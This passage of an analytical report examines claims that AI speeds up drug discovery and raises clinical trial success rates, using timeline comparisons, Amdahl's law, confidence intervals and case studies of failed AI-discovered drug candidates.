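| DSP-1181 | "Exploratory research phase", no dates | Under 12 months | 350 | Yes | 4.5 years | Sumitomo, as partner |
| DDR1 molecules | Choice of target to laboratory tests | 46 days | 6 | Yes | 10–20 years for the whole process | WuXi, as co-author |
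| Exscientia's first seven candidates | Project start to candidate | 12 months on average | Not given | Not given | None | Nobody outside |
| PKC-theta drug | Start of design to candidate | 11 months | 150 | Yes | None | Nobody outside |
| Insilico's 22 candidates | Start not defined, ends at candidate | 13 months on average | About 70 each | Varied | "Multiple years" | Nobody outside |

Even the number of molecules varies between accounts. For a cancer drug that Exscientia developed with the German company Evotec, Tanaka gave 225 compounds, while CAS gave 163, citing Exscientia's prospectus. In a case study, the University of Dundee praises a project for GlaxoSmithKline that needed only 85 compounds, against an industry benchmark of 2,500. But the case study describes the result as a lead molecule, while Tanaka's 2,500 covers the whole path to a candidate. If the 85 compounds produced only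 a lead, much of the work needed to reach a candidate remained.

The averages also leave out projects that never produced a candidate, because those have no finishing time. A company that abandons its slowest projects will therefore report a shorter average time. Insilico similarly reported that 100% of its candidates advanced to the studies needed for human trials, not counting those it had stopped for "strategic reasons". Excluding stopped projects raises the reported success rate.

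The conventional figures have problems too. Tanaka took the five years and 2,500 compounds from a 2010 paper on research productivity by Paul and colleagues, so the figures describe how drug companies worked before then. Chemists without AI may have become faster since. The figures also cover both easy and difficult targets, whereas AI companies have often chosen targets with plenty of published data.

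Even so, AI has probably saved these companies a good deal of time. Exscientia and Insilico worked separately and reported almost the same average over 29 candidates. The saving is also plausible because a team that makes 70 or 350 molecules instead of 2,500 has far fewer experiments to wait for. The averages suggest that AI-led discovery is about four times as fast as the 4.5-year benchmark, but the true figure is likely to be lower because nearly every choice in the comparison favours the companies that made it.

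### Rentosertib's calendar

Rentosertib, Insilico's pill for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, is the best test of how much time AI saves overall, because its timeline now runs from the choice of target to a Phase III trial.

To find the target, Insilico's software searched biological data for proteins that might drive the disease. It also scanned papers, patents and trial records for evidence that other researchers had already linked those proteins to the disease. This produced 20 possible targets, and the company chose TNIK. Chemistry42 then generated molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made and tested some of them and improved the best. Zhavoronkov told Fortune (2021) that Insilico had needed about a fiftieth as many molecules as a traditional company might, which would be 50 against the benchmark of 2,500.

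Insilico named the molecule as its candidate in February 2021. *Artificial Intelligence in Drug Discovery and Development*, a 2026 review, puts this about 18 months after AI identified the target, which places the start around August 2019. Insilico's scientists reported reaching Phase I in under 30 months, or by about February 2022. A journal published the discovery work in 2024, so outside scientists have reviewed it, but reviewers don't normally check the dates a company reports.

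The later dates are easier to check because Insilico Medicine (2026) announced the first Phase III dose on 9 September and the trial has a public registry entry. In the table below, the conventional time to a candidate is the 4.5-year benchmark, and the other conventional times are US averages from Sertkaya and colleagues.

| Stage | Rentosertib's dates | Rentosertib, months | Conventional, months |
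|---|---|---|---|
| Target to candidate | August 2019 to February 2021 | 18 | 54 |
| Candidate to Phase I | To about February 2022 | 12 | 31 |
| Phase I to start of Phase III | To September 2026 | 55 | 44 |
| Start of Phase III to main results | To October 2029 (estimated) | 37 | 26 |
| Total | | 122 | 155 |

Rentosertib was 55 months ahead of the conventional programme when it reached Phase I. If Phase III finishes on schedule, that lead will have shrunk to 33 months. The lead is probably smaller than that, because the conventional programme's 26 months for Phase III also include preparing the application, up to the start of the regulator's review.

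The design of the Phase III trial explains part of the lost time. According to 金融界's *英矽智能候选药Rentosertib针对特发性肺纤维化的III期试验完成首例患者入组及给药* (2026), the investigators plan to enrol 320 people at 47 hospitals in China and follow each for 52 weeks. They will measure how quickly patients lose lung capacity, meaning the amount of air they can force out in one breath. This capacity declines gradually, so however quickly Insilico found the molecule, the investigators would still need a long trial to tell whether it slows the loss.

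The overall saving of 33 months could come mostly from the choice of benchmark. *AI in Drug Discovery*, a critical review from 2026, puts the conventional path from target to Phase I at three to six years, whereas the table's figures add up to just over seven. With the shorter estimate, a conventional programme would take between 106 and 142 months to reach the same point as rentosertib, whose 122 months would be about average. The shorter estimate may be unfair to Insilico, since a new target usually requires more work than a familiar one.

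In February 2021, Zhavoronkov told Fortune that human tests would begin "hopefully before the end of the year". The tests did begin that year, with a small trial of a very low dose. Fortune added that, if the tests succeeded, a drug might reach the market "within a few years". Almost six years later, the drug, rentosertib, has only just entered Phase III.

### How much a faster start saves overall

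A simple formula shows why a large gain in the laboratory becomes a smaller one for patients. Suppose that a share *f* of a process becomes *s* times as fast and the rest stays the same. Then:

new time = old time × (1 − *f* + *f*/*s*)

The term 1 − *f* is the time spent on work that takes as long as before, and *f*/*s* is the time now spent on the work that got faster. Computer scientists call this relationship Amdahl's law and use it to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up.

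Take a drug programme that lasts 12 years, and suppose that AI cuts the first 4.5 years, from target to candidate, to 1.5. The share is 4.5/12 = 0.375 and the speed-up is 3, so:

12 × (1 − 0.375 + 0.375/3) = 12 × 0.75 = 9 years

Although discovery is three times as fast, the whole programme is only a quarter, or three years, shorter. That saving is still valuable to somebody waiting for the drug, provided that the drug works, but a reader who sees only the laboratory figure could easily expect too much. UKRI, for instance, moves directly from faster early research to the prediction that AI can "drastically cut time-to-market".

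Making discovery even faster saves little additional time. With discovery at ten times its original speed, the programme would take just under eight years, and it would still take 7.5 years if discovery took no time at all.

The formula also shows how much the DDR1 result could shorten a whole programme. Suppose that finding the first active molecules normally takes one year of the 12, and that AI reduces this to 46 days. That step becomes about eight times as fast, but the programme still takes a little over 11 years.

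In this example, the later stages (animal studies, human trials and regulatory review) take 7.5 years. Shortening them by 40% would save three years, as much as tripling the speed of discovery.

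## Success rates of AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials

Faster discovery saves patients a few years at best. A higher success rate could help them more, since about 93% of the drugs that enter human trials never reach patients. The main evidence that AI has raised the success rate is the widely quoted finding that 80–90% of AI-discovered drugs passed the first phase of trials. The rate for the whole industry was 47% in Chancellor's figures.

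### The 2024 count

The 80–90% figure comes from *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (Jayatunga and colleagues, 2024), a study from Boston Consulting Group, which advises drug companies. The researchers searched the pipelines of more than 100 AI-native biotechs, according to *The Omics-Driven Machine Learning Path to Cost-Effective Precision Medicine*, a review about kidney disease. They counted 75 molecules that had entered human trials since 2015. They excluded drugs that large companies had found with their own AI.

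The study's definition of "AI-discovered" was loose, covering new small molecules, antibodies and other biological drugs, vaccines, old drugs with a new use, and any drug aimed at a target that AI had found. About half of the molecules in Phase I and II were for cancer.

By December 2023, 24 of the molecules had completed Phase I, and the researchers judged 21 (87.5%) successful. Ten had completed Phase II, and four of those were successful. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development*, a summary of the study, gives the historical average success rates as roughly 40–65% in Phase I and 30–40% in Phase II.

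The study's abstract does not define "successful." The summary attributes many of the Phase I failures and several of the Phase II failures to business decisions, so the researchers evidently counted drugs dropped for business reasons as failures, as Chancellor did. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review, reports that 67 of the 75 molecules were still in trials in 2023. Eight had therefore left, close to the nine failures across the two phases, which suggests that a drug failed if its company stopped developing it. If so, a drug that finished Phase I safely and then waited for funding would have counted as a success, whereas Chancellor would not have counted it as one until it moved to the next phase.

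The Phase I success rate depends heavily on how success is defined. *Artificial Intelligence in Small-Molecule Drug Discovery* describes the Phase I safety of DSP-1181, Exscientia's early AI-designed drug, as favourable, yet Sumitomo dropped it. The drug therefore counts as a success if the criterion is safety, but not if it is reaching Phase II. Reclassifying four of the 21 successes as failures would lower the Phase I rate from 87.5% to 71%.

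The two sets of figures also use different units. Jayatunga and colleagues counted molecules, while Chancellor counted each pairing of a drug with a disease. If a company tests a molecule in two diseases, each programme has a 47.3% chance of moving on, and the two results are independent, then the chance that at least one moves on is 1 − 0.527² = 72%. Results for the same molecule are rarely independent, particularly on safety, so the real difference is smaller, but counting molecules will still tend to give the higher rate.

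### What 24 and 10 drugs can show

A small group of drugs can do much better or worse than the true rate by luck. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true rates that fit the result reasonably well. One common version, the Wilson interval, contains every rate *p* that satisfies this condition, where *n* is the number of drugs:

distance between the observed share and *p* ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

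For 21 of 24, the observed share is 0.875. The lower limit is 69% because 1.96 × √(0.69 × 0.31/24) = 0.185, which is the distance from 0.69 to 0.875. The upper limit is 96%. For 4 of 10, the same method gives 17% to 69%.

The published range of 80–90% is much too narrow to be a margin of error, since one more success would have raised the result to 92%.

How impressive the Phase I result is depends on the success rate it is compared with. The table shows how often at least 21 of 24 drugs would pass at several possible true rates, including the FDA's figure of about 70%, which AIAIAI.FYI cites.

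| True Phase I rate | Where the rate comes from | Chance of 21 or more passes |
|---|---|---|
| 47.3% | Chancellor, 2014–23 | About 1 in 20,000 |
| 65% | Top of the historical range in the summary of the study | 1.3% |
| 70% | FDA | 4.2% |
| 75% | Chancellor, 2006–08 (a little below the actual rate) | 11.5% |

Luck cannot explain the gap between the success rate of AI-discovered drugs and Chancellor's recent average, and it is an unlikely explanation even if the expected success rate is 65%. But the result would not be very surprising if the expected rate were what the whole industry achieved in 2006–08.

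Ten drugs are too few to show whether AI helps in Phase II. If AI made no difference and the true success rate was Chancellor's 28%, four or more of ten drugs would pass 30% of the time. If AI had doubled the rate to 56%, four or fewer would pass 24% of the time. The observed four out of ten is therefore consistent with both. A true rate below 17% or above 69% is unlikely, but few people had predicted either. With 100 drugs and the same 40% pass rate, the range would narrow to 31% to 50%, which would rule out 28%.

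*Drugging the Undruggable in Oncology*, a 2026 review, gives the usual interpretation of the study's two results, which is that AI designs well-behaved molecules but does not yet make it more likely that acting on the target will help patients. That may well be right, but half of the argument depends on ten drugs. The review also warns that the data came from a small, non-random sample, a problem that confidence intervals do not correct.

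### Other explanations for the Phase I result

Jayatunga and colleagues argued that AI is very good at designing or choosing molecules with drug-like properties, so fewer of them would turn out to be toxic or break down too fast in the body. Several other features of the 24 drugs could have produced the same result.

Some of the 24 drugs were repurposed. A repurposed drug has usually been through Phase I for its original use, so Phase I is not much of a test for it. Repurposed drugs dominated the AI pipeline before 2020 and made up about 15% of it by 2023. Their share of the 24 was probably higher than 15%, because drugs that had finished Phase I by the end of 2023 tended to be the earlier entrants. If four of the 24 were repurposed and all four passed, the other drugs passed at a rate of 17 out of 20, or 85%. If half were repurposed and all of those passed, the rate for the others was 9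 out of 12, or 75%, with an interval of 47% to 91%, which includes the industry average. Drugs that an AI company licensed from another firm raise the same problem if that firm had already tested them in people.

Familiar targets may have helped too. *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* cites Bender and colleagues, who note that most AI programmes work on established biology and use chemistry that is less likely to cause safety problems. If earlier drugs have acted on a target without harming people, a new drug for that target is more likely to be safe, whether or not AI designed it. It is hard to say how much this contributed, because an earlier Boston Consulting Group analysis of 24 AI-native companies found detailed information on targets for only about a quarter of their programmes. Familiar targets should also have helped in Phase II, because researchers often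 already know that acting on them treats the disease. The study found no clear advantage there, though with only ten drugs it could easily have missed one.

PitchBook, a firm that sells data on private investment, offered almost the opposite explanation, suggesting that the higher Phase I rates "may reflect improved target selection", according to BioSpace's *AI-Enabled Clinical Improvements Confirm Biotech Hype as Success Rates Rise*. This is less convincing, because better targets should mostly raise success rates in Phase II, and the programmes that Roland examined for the IQVIA Institute used AI more often for the molecule than for the target.

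The large number of cancer drugs probably did not inflate the result. Cancer drugs are less likely than average to win approval, so if anything they should have lowered it. However, doctors accept worse side effects in cancer patients than in healthy volunteers. Companies also often run Phase I and II of a cancer drug as one continuous trial, which leaves more room for judgement about when the drug has passed Phase I.

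Small companies also have more reason than large ones to continue with a drug after a mediocre Phase I. A company with dozens of projects can drop one and work on the others, but a start-up with two drugs has more to lose, especially if it has told investors that its software finds better molecules. Chancellor attributed much of the industry's falling Phase I success rate to companies stopping sooner, so start-ups that carried on would look unusually successful at that stage.

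Roland's study is the best available check on this because it compares AI-enabled programmes at small companies with programmes without AI at companies of the same type and size. In the latest three-year period, 75% of the AI-enabled programmes succeeded in Phase I, which Roland describes as a substantial advantage. In Phase II, the two groups had similar success rates. If the AI companies had just been advancing weak drugs, more of their drugs should have failed in Phase II. The similar rates also make it harder to attribute the whole Phase I advantage to company size.

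Selective reporting may also have raised the Phase I success rate. Jayatunga and colleagues worked from company pipelines, where failures are easier to miss than successes because a start-up may close or quietly remove a drug from its website. Six missing failures would lower the rate to 70%, and it would take 20 to lower it to the industry's 47%. Six is possible, but 20 is unlikely because the researchers found only 75 molecules in total and most trials leave a public registry entry.

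Timing could have a similar effect. A success rate for one phase normally leaves out drugs that are still in it. If companies reach and announce successes sooner than failures, a young group of drugs will look better than it is. The AI group was very young, because the number of molecules in trials was growing by more than 60% a year, and only 24 of the 75 had completed Phase I. In *Benchmarking R&D success rates of leading pharmaceutical companies*, Schuhmacher, Hinder and colleagues (2025) avoided biases in phase-by-phase rates by comparing the number of drugs that entered Phase I with the number the FDA approved. It is too early to do that for AI-discovered drugs.

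These explanations can overlap, and together they could account for a good part of the gap between 87.5% and 47%. Given Roland's result, a smaller advantage would probably remain.

### Later counts

Roland's 75% is lower than the 2024 figure but within its interval of 69% to 96%. In both analyses, AI-discovered drugs did better than recent averages in Phase I but showed no visible advantage in Phase II. Roland's analysis included only programmes whose use of AI the institute had verified, which is better than taking companies at their word but made the group "relatively small". Roland's article does not give the number of programmes or the exact rate for the companies without AI. The comparison accounts for company size but, as described, not for how familiar the targets were. Industry-wide success rates had not changed from the year before.

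Other accounts are similar. *How well are AI-discovered drugs faring in the clinic?* (Bilodeau, 2026) cites a 2025 *Nature Biotechnology* article for the claim that AI drugs do better in Phase I, and warns that the advantage may not last. The *Nature Medicine* report of rentosertib's Phase II trial acknowledges that AI-discovered drugs had failed in Phase II about as often as others. Several of its authors work for Insilico, which has no obvious reason to play down what AI can do, although a modest record for the field makes rentosertib's result stand out.

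*Clinical-stage AI-enabled therapeutic assets*, which Haque, Sai-Palm and colleagues presented at the 2026 meeting of the American Society of Clinical Oncology, is the largest recent count with a published method. By December 2025, 63 companies had put 117 AI-enabled drugs into human trials. Sixty of the drugs, or 51%, had completed Phase I, and eight had completed Phase II. These figures are as reported in *AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials 2026* (2026) by IntuitionLabs, a consultancy that sells AI services to drug companies.

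The 51% is the share of drugs that had completed Phase I, which is not a success rate. A drug can complete a trial without passing it, and while some of the other 57 drugs may have failed, many may still have been in Phase I. Haque and colleagues also found eight drugs that had completed Phase II, two years after Jayatunga and colleagues had found ten. The true number cannot have fallen, so the two teams must have used different rules for which drugs to include or what counted as completing a trial.

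| Count | Data up to | What it covered | Phase I | Phase II |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jayatunga and colleagues | December 2023 | 75 molecules from AI-native biotechs | 21 of 24 passed | 4 of 10 passed |
| Roland | 2025 | Verified AI programmes at small companies | 75% passed | Similar to companies without AI |
| Haque and colleagues | December 2025 | 117 AI-enabled drugs at 63 companies | 60 completed | 8 completed |

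Totals from industry trackers differ even more. IntuitionLabs, citing the tracker Medspark, reports that the number of AI-designed programmes rose from roughly two dozen in late 2023 to more than 173 in early 2026. But 67 of the molecules in Jayatunga and colleagues' study were already in trials in 2023, so much of the apparent sevenfold growth could come from changes in what the tracker included.

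### The projected doubling

Jayatunga and colleagues combined their own success rates for Phases I and II with the historical rate for Phase III. From these, they estimated that a drug's chance of passing every phase would rise from 5–10% to 9–18%. *Clinical potential of AI in drug discovery and development* describes this increase as a doubling of research productivity.

Both ends of the range rise by a factor of 1.8. The Phase I rate of 87.5% is 1.85 times Chancellor's 47.3%, so the improvement in Phase I is enough to account for the whole projection. Repeating the calculation with Chancellor's rates for Phase III and regulatory review gives:

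0.875 × 0.40 × 0.550 × 0.918 = 0.177

This is well above the industry's 6.7%, but part of the difference comes from using 40% for Phase II, which could be luck. Using Chancellor's 28% for Phase II instead gives 12%, and also using Roland's 75% for Phase I gives 11%. The lower limits of both confidence intervals give 6%, slightly below the industry average, and the upper limits give 33%. Both rates are unlikely to be at the same extreme, but a projection from so few drugs could easily be wrong by a large factor.

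The multiplication also assumes that the additional drugs passing Phase I are as good as those that would have passed anyway. Suppose that 1,000 drugs enter Phase I and 875 pass instead of the usual 473, but none of the extra 402 works. Then 132 drugs would still pass Phase II, so the Phase II success rate would fall to 15%, and regulators would approve the same 67 drugs. This extreme case is probably wrong, because if the true rate were 15%, at least four of ten drugs would pass only about 5% of the time. A milder version, in which the extra drugs do somewhat worse than the rest, fits the results.

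Almost no Phase III data exist for AI-discovered drugs. The 2024 study used the historical success rate instead, and in 2026 Roland found too few AI-enabled programmes at that stage to analyse.

Even if the success rate did double, productivity would not double, because every extra drug that passes an early phase has to go through a more expensive one. Chancellor's success rates and the costs from Sertkaya and colleagues imply that companies spend about $434 million on trials and review for each approved drug. With the higher rates for Phases I and II, the chance of approval would be more than two and a half times as high, at 17.7%, but this spending would fall by only a quarter, to about $324 million.

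### How the 80–90% figure spread

The abstract of the 2024 study includes a caveat about the small Phase II sample but none about Phase I, and it omits that the 80–90% Phase I success rate came from 24 drugs. Someone who read only the abstract could repeat the figure accurately and still give a misleading impression.

*Digital Alchemy*, a review of machine learning in drug discovery, compares Phase I success rates of 80–90% for AI-discovered drugs with 40–65% for others. It concludes that this "significantly improves the probability of success for new drugs", without giving the sample size or the Phase II result alongside. That conclusion holds only if the advantage persists in later phases. IPT's *Digital*, a trade magazine article, calls the rates "dramatically higher than historical averages", also without giving the sample size alongside.

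Headlines went further. AI CERTS, which sells AI certificates, titled its article *AI-Accelerated Pharmacology Drives 90% Phase I Wins*, giving only the top of the range and crediting AI with the result. The article itself included the researchers' caution that this was a first look. BioSpace claimed in its headline that the improvements "confirm biotech hype", but its article quoted PitchBook calling the dataset "nascent" and noted that AI-focused biotechs had completed only ten trials.

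Boston Consulting Group was also optimistic about its own study. In *How Successful Are AI-Discovered Drugs in Clinical Trials?*, a summary on the firm's website, Jayanth saw reason to think that AI could "further improve clinical performance, especially in Phase II and III trials". The study gave little support for the word "further", since it had found an average Phase II rate and had no Phase III rate. Meier, who co-wrote the study, was more careful in an interview republished by Human Progress, calling it a major milestone that AI-discovered molecules now routinely enter trials and saying that an "even bigger milestone" would come when they made it through.

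Stating the limits of these results takes little space. The kidney disease review reports both results as counts, 21 of 24 and four of ten, and notes in the same few sentences that the samples are small.

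## What happened to the leading drug candidates

Success rates show how often AI-discovered drugs fail, but not why. The cause matters because AI contributed different things to different drugs. If a drug reaches its target in the body and patients get no better, the target was probably wrong, which counts against the method that picked it. If a drug causes harm at doses too low to help, the problem may be the molecule. If a company stops a trial to save money, or the trial measured the disease badly, the result is weak evidence about AI.

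Six prominent drug candidates failed in trials or lost their companies' support between 2023 and 2025. AI, or a closely related method, had found the target for two of them, designed the molecule for two, and picked a promising compound for the other two.

### Targets that AI found

VRG50635, a pill for amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), provides the clearest evidence about a target chosen with AI. ALS destroys the nerve cells that control movement. Verge Genomics, a Californian company, used its AI platform to analyse more than 11.4 million data points from patients' tissue and genes. The company concluded that ALS involves a fault in the system nerve cells use to break down waste, and that blocking a protein called PIKfyve could correct it. The drug restored this system in nerve cells from patients.

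The Phase I trial had no placebo group. Instead, investigators followed 54 patients for eight weeks without the drug to see how quickly each was getting worse. Fifty of them then started on 400 mg a day, and those who could tolerate it moved up to 600 mg and then 800 mg at eight-week intervals.

Cadavid, Scannevin and colleagues, five of them Verge employees, reported the outcome in *Top Line Results of the Phase 1b … Study of the PIKfyve Inhibitor VRG50635*. Patients lost everyday abilities such as walking and swallowing about as quickly on the drug as before it, and those with higher drug levels did no better. Yet the drug was reaching the right place, since in the 11 patients who had a lumbar puncture at week 32, its level in the spinal fluid was higher than the level that blocks 90% of PIKfyve's activity.

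Worryingly, blood levels of neurofilament, a protein that damaged nerve cells release, rose quickly and stayed high. The researchers think the drug made cells export more of the protein without damaging them. That would explain why patients did not decline faster, but the trial could not prove it.

Verge stopped the trial after the drug failed a prespecified efficacy analysis, according to Fierce Biotech's *Verge Genomics drops sole clinical candidate in return to AI drug discovery roots*. The drug probably failed because PIKfyve was the wrong target, since too little drug is an unlikely explanation. This is uncertain because about a third of the patients stopped before reaching 600 mg, and the 11 with spinal fluid results may have tolerated the drug unusually well, as they were still in the trial at week 32. Blocking PIKfyve might also work better in people who have lost fewer nerve cells.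 Verge has no other drug in trials and now focuses on the AI platform that picked PIKfyve, which it offers to other companies as a way to improve their success rates.

BenevolentAI, which had proposed baricitinib for COVID-19, also developed BEN-2293, an ointment for eczema. The ointment blocks three related receptors, TrkA, TrkB and TrkC, and the company hoped this would reduce both itch and inflammation. BenevolentAI's platform had identified this approach, according to Fierce Biotech's *BenevolentAI, cruel R&D*.

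After a first safety test in 32 people, the company compared the ointment with a placebo in 91 adults with mild to moderate eczema. Forty-nine used BEN-2293 and 42 used the placebo, twice a day for 28 days. Neither the patients nor the investigators knew who was using which, according to the EU Clinical Trials Register's *A First-in-Human, Double-Blind … Study* (2023).

The ointment was safe but did not significantly reduce itch or the extent and severity of the eczema. BenevolentAI (2023) began its announcement of these results by saying that the trial had "successfully met" its primary endpoint, which was safety. But the company had made the trial large enough to detect a useful effect on both symptoms, so it could not blame the failure on having too few patients.

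BenevolentAI then pointed to patients whose eczema covered at least 20% of their skin. An initial analysis suggested that the ointment worked better in people with more extensive disease, with a p-value of 0.03, meaning that chance alone would produce a pattern at least that strong about 3% of the time. That would be fairly good evidence if the company had planned in advance to test only this pattern, but it is much weaker after the main comparisons have failed, because a company that looks at enough subgroups will usually find one that seems to benefit.

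According to BenevolentAI's summary for Dutch participants, *Samenvatting van onderzoeksresultaten voor deelnemers* (2023), skin samples showed that BEN-2293 was absorbed well. Biological markers in the samples suggested improvement, but the change was not significant. Patients' eczema improved on the ointment, but probably not by much more than on the placebo. Any greasy ointment can soothe dry skin, so the placebo was fairly difficult to outperform.

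The skin samples suggest that the drug probably didn't fail because too little of it reached the skin, so the most likely explanation is again that the target was wrong. The evidence for this is weaker than it was for VRG50635, because a drug can be present in the skin without blocking enough of its receptors, and BenevolentAI did not mention a direct measurement of receptor blocking in its summary.

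### Molecules designed for known targets

Exscientia and Evotec invented EXS-21546, which blocks the A2A receptor that tumours use to hold back immune cells. Biologists already knew about this target, so the role of AI was to help design the molecule. The companies planned to give it alongside an existing immunotherapy to up to 110 patients with kidney or lung cancer, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet.

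Exscientia ended its trial of EXS-21546 when only six patients had enrolled, according to LARVOL's *EXS21546*, a record of changes to the trial's registry entry. In October 2023, Exscientia said that the drug would need to block most of the A2A receptors for a long time to have an effect, and that results from another company supported this. Exscientia's modelling suggested that it would be hard to achieve a suitable therapeutic index, the margin between a dose that works and a dose that harms.

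The cause would therefore be that too little of the drug reached its target, because patients could not safely take enough. But a model predicted this, and six patients were too few to confirm or refute it. Money was also a factor. Exscientia announced the decision as part of a plan to focus on its most valuable cancer drugs and make its cash last well into 2026. But it had $508.6 million at the time, so it could have afforded to continue if it had thought the drug promising.

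Exscientia still believed in the target and hoped to find a partner for its next A2A compounds. In effect, it blamed the molecule, which its software was supposed to get right. But the software can only optimise a molecule for the goal people give it. If the need for such prolonged blocking became clear only after the design was finished, chemists working without AI would have made the same mistake.

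The second molecule, SGR-2921, came from Schrödinger, whose simulations also helped produce zasocitinib. It blocks CDC7, a protein cells use to copy their DNA, and was meant to treat acute myeloid leukaemia, a fast-moving blood cancer. Schrödinger (2022) reported that its platform had assessed 79 billion compounds by computer and that chemists had made only 226. The company described the platform as physics-based, so SGR-2921 counts as an AI-discovered drug only under a broad definition.

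In laboratory tests on about 300 types of cancer cell, leukaemia cells of this kind were the most sensitive to SGR-2921. The drug also limited tumour growth in mice at doses the animals tolerated. Schrödinger then tested rising doses in patients whose disease had returned or resisted treatment. The trial enrolled 66 people, according to LARVOL's *SGR-2921*.

In August 2025, Schrödinger stopped developing SGR-2921 after two patients died and the drug was considered to have contributed to their deaths. The company had seen early signs that SGR-2921 worked against the leukaemia. But it had hoped to combine the drug with standard treatments, which are already harsh, and adding such a toxic drug to them would be hard.

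Toxicity is clearly the cause here, but it could come from either the molecule or its target, CDC7. Healthy blood-forming cells also copy their DNA, so blocking CDC7 might be dangerous whichever molecule does it. If other CDC7 blockers had proved safe in patients, that would point to the molecule, but there are few to compare. After Schrödinger withdrew, Oncology Pipeline counted only two active CDC7 projects in the industry, and Eli Lilly had already given up on its own.

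### Early promise that faded

Recursion was founded on REC-994, a drug for cerebral cavernous malformations, which are clusters of leaky blood vessels in the brain that can bleed or cause seizures. Chris Gibson began the work as a graduate student at the University of Utah. He and his colleagues switched off CCM2, a gene linked to the inherited form of the disease, in human blood vessel cells. They then used the earliest version of Recursion's image-based screening to test 2,100 known drugs and other compounds on these cells. After further tests of the best compounds in cells and mice, two remained.

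One candidate was tempol. *Cerebral cavernous malformations*, a review of the disease, identifies it as REC-994. Tempol removes superoxide, a reactive form of oxygen that can damage cells. It was an existing compound for which AI found a new use, so it meets only the loose definition of an AI-discovered drug.

Recursion gave 62 patients a placebo, 200 mg of the drug or 400 mg of the drug each day for a year. The trial mainly tested safety and was too small to show reliably whether the drug worked. The first results were poor, with no improvement in what patients or their doctors reported, according to BioSpace's *Recursion Reports Thin Mid-Stage Efficacy Data for Rare Brain Disease Therapy*.

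At a stroke conference in February 2025, Recursion (2025) presented the brain scans as more promising:

| | 400 mg | 200 mg | Placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with scan results | 20 | 17 | 18 |
| Share whose lesions shrank | 50% | Similar to placebo | 28% |
| Average change in lesion volume | −457 mm³ | +61 mm³ | +53 mm³ |
| P-value against placebo | 0.449 | 0.987 | – |

The percentages represent ten patients on the higher dose and five on placebo. If the drug did nothing, a difference in volume at least as large as the one Recursion saw would occur about 45% of the time. Patients on 400 mg also seemed to cope better with daily life by the end of the year, but more of them had started in poor condition, so they had more room to improve.

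The trial's extension was a fairer test, because patients who had taken the placebo switched to 400 mg. If the drug worked, they should have started to improve. They did not, and the trends in the original 400 mg group faded too. In a statement published in Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *Recursion’s REC-994* (2025), Recursion acknowledged that the results resembled what it would expect without treatment. The data left the company little choice but to drop the drug, which it did in May 2025. Global Genes reported that Gibson described the wider cuts Recursion made at the time as a "decisive, data-led portfolio strategy".

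It is not clear why REC-994 failed. Removing superoxide may not help patients, or too little of the drug may have reached the lesions. Recursion's announcement of the results did not include a measurement of the drug in the brain. Either way, the drug had made cells look healthy and had helped mice, but those results were not enough to predict a benefit in people.

In May 2026 the patient group took over the drug's development, and it plans to study which patients responded and why, according to Alliance to Cure Cavernous Malformation's *REC-994 Assets Transferred*. This will be difficult because lesions sometimes shrink on their own, as they did in those five patients on placebo.

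Ulotaront, a schizophrenia drug, got much further. *Novel Compounds in the Treatment of Schizophrenia*, a 2020s review, confirms that its developers used SmartCube, a system that records how mice behave after receiving a compound. The system then uses machine learning to compare that behaviour with the effects of known psychiatric drugs. The researchers could therefore look for a useful effect on behaviour without first choosing a target. Ulotaront turned out to act mainly on a receptor called TAAR1, whereas existing antipsychotics mostly block dopamine receptors.

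In Phase II, 245 patients with an acute relapse took ulotaront or a placebo for four weeks. Scores on the standard symptom scale fell by 7.5 points more on the drug than on the placebo, a clear success. But the placebo group's score fell by only 9.7 points. Before the Phase III results appeared, the review *New and emerging treatments for schizophrenia* had already described that drop as low compared with other recent trials.

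Two six-week Phase III trials followed, with about 900 patients in total. Sumitomo and its partner Otsuka announced in July 2023 that both trials had missed their main goals, according to *Schizophrenia management*, a review of current and experimental drugs. The companies said a large placebo response might have hidden the drug's effect.

In Phase II, patients on ulotaront improved by 17.2 points, compared with 9.7 points for patients on placebo. If patients on placebo in a later trial improved by 17 points, the drug would appear useless even if it worked as well as before. Symptom scales depend on interviews, and people in psychiatric trials often improve because of the attention and care they receive.

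But the same figures fit a drug that had little effect and looked good in Phase II because the placebo group did unusually badly. According to *Ulotaront*, a review of the early evidence, Phase II also included only people aged 18 to 40 and let doctors adjust the dose, while the Phase III trials accepted people up to 65 and fixed the dose. A poor trial measure may be the cause, but the drug may simply not work well enough.

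### The causes compared

| Drug | AI's main contribution | Stage reached | Most likely cause of failure | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VRG50635 | Target | Phase I | Wrong target | Whether earlier treatment would help |
| BEN-2293 | Target | Phase II | Wrong target | Whether it blocked enough of its receptors |
| EXS-21546 | Molecule | Phase I/II | Too little drug at the target | How much the decision was about money |
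| SGR-2921 | Molecule, mainly through physics-based simulation | Phase I | Toxicity | Whether the target or the molecule caused it |
| REC-994 | New use for a known compound | Phase II | Not known | Wrong target or too little drug |
| Ulotaront | Picking the compound by its effect on mice | Phase III | Not known | Large placebo response or weak drug |

None of the six drugs was dropped purely for business reasons. Those whose targets AI found seem to have failed because of the target, and those whose molecules AI helped design failed over dose or safety. Two of the six probably had problems with their molecules, which complicates the popular view that AI is good at molecules and bad at targets. These drugs are well known because they failed, so they cannot show how often AI gets either step wrong.

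Most of the explanations also come from the companies themselves. A company that sells investors on its AI platform would rather blame one molecule, one trial or a change of strategy than the platform. This makes Verge's results unusually valuable, because its own researchers reported that the drug reached its target but did not help.

### Rentosertib's Phase IIa trial

Rentosertib is the best evidence that a drug whose target and molecule both came from AI can help patients. According to AIAIAI.FYI, one of the lead investigators says nobody had previously linked its target, TNIK, to fibrosis. If so, the trial tested a new idea about the disease as well as a new molecule.

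The trial took place at 21 hospitals and other sites in China and included 71 people with idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which usually kills within a few years. *A Scoping Review of Emerging Treatments in the Pipeline for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* describes four groups, which took 30 mg of the drug once a day, 30 mg twice a day, 60 mg once a day or a placebo. Treatment lasted 12 weeks, and patients could keep taking their usual medicines.

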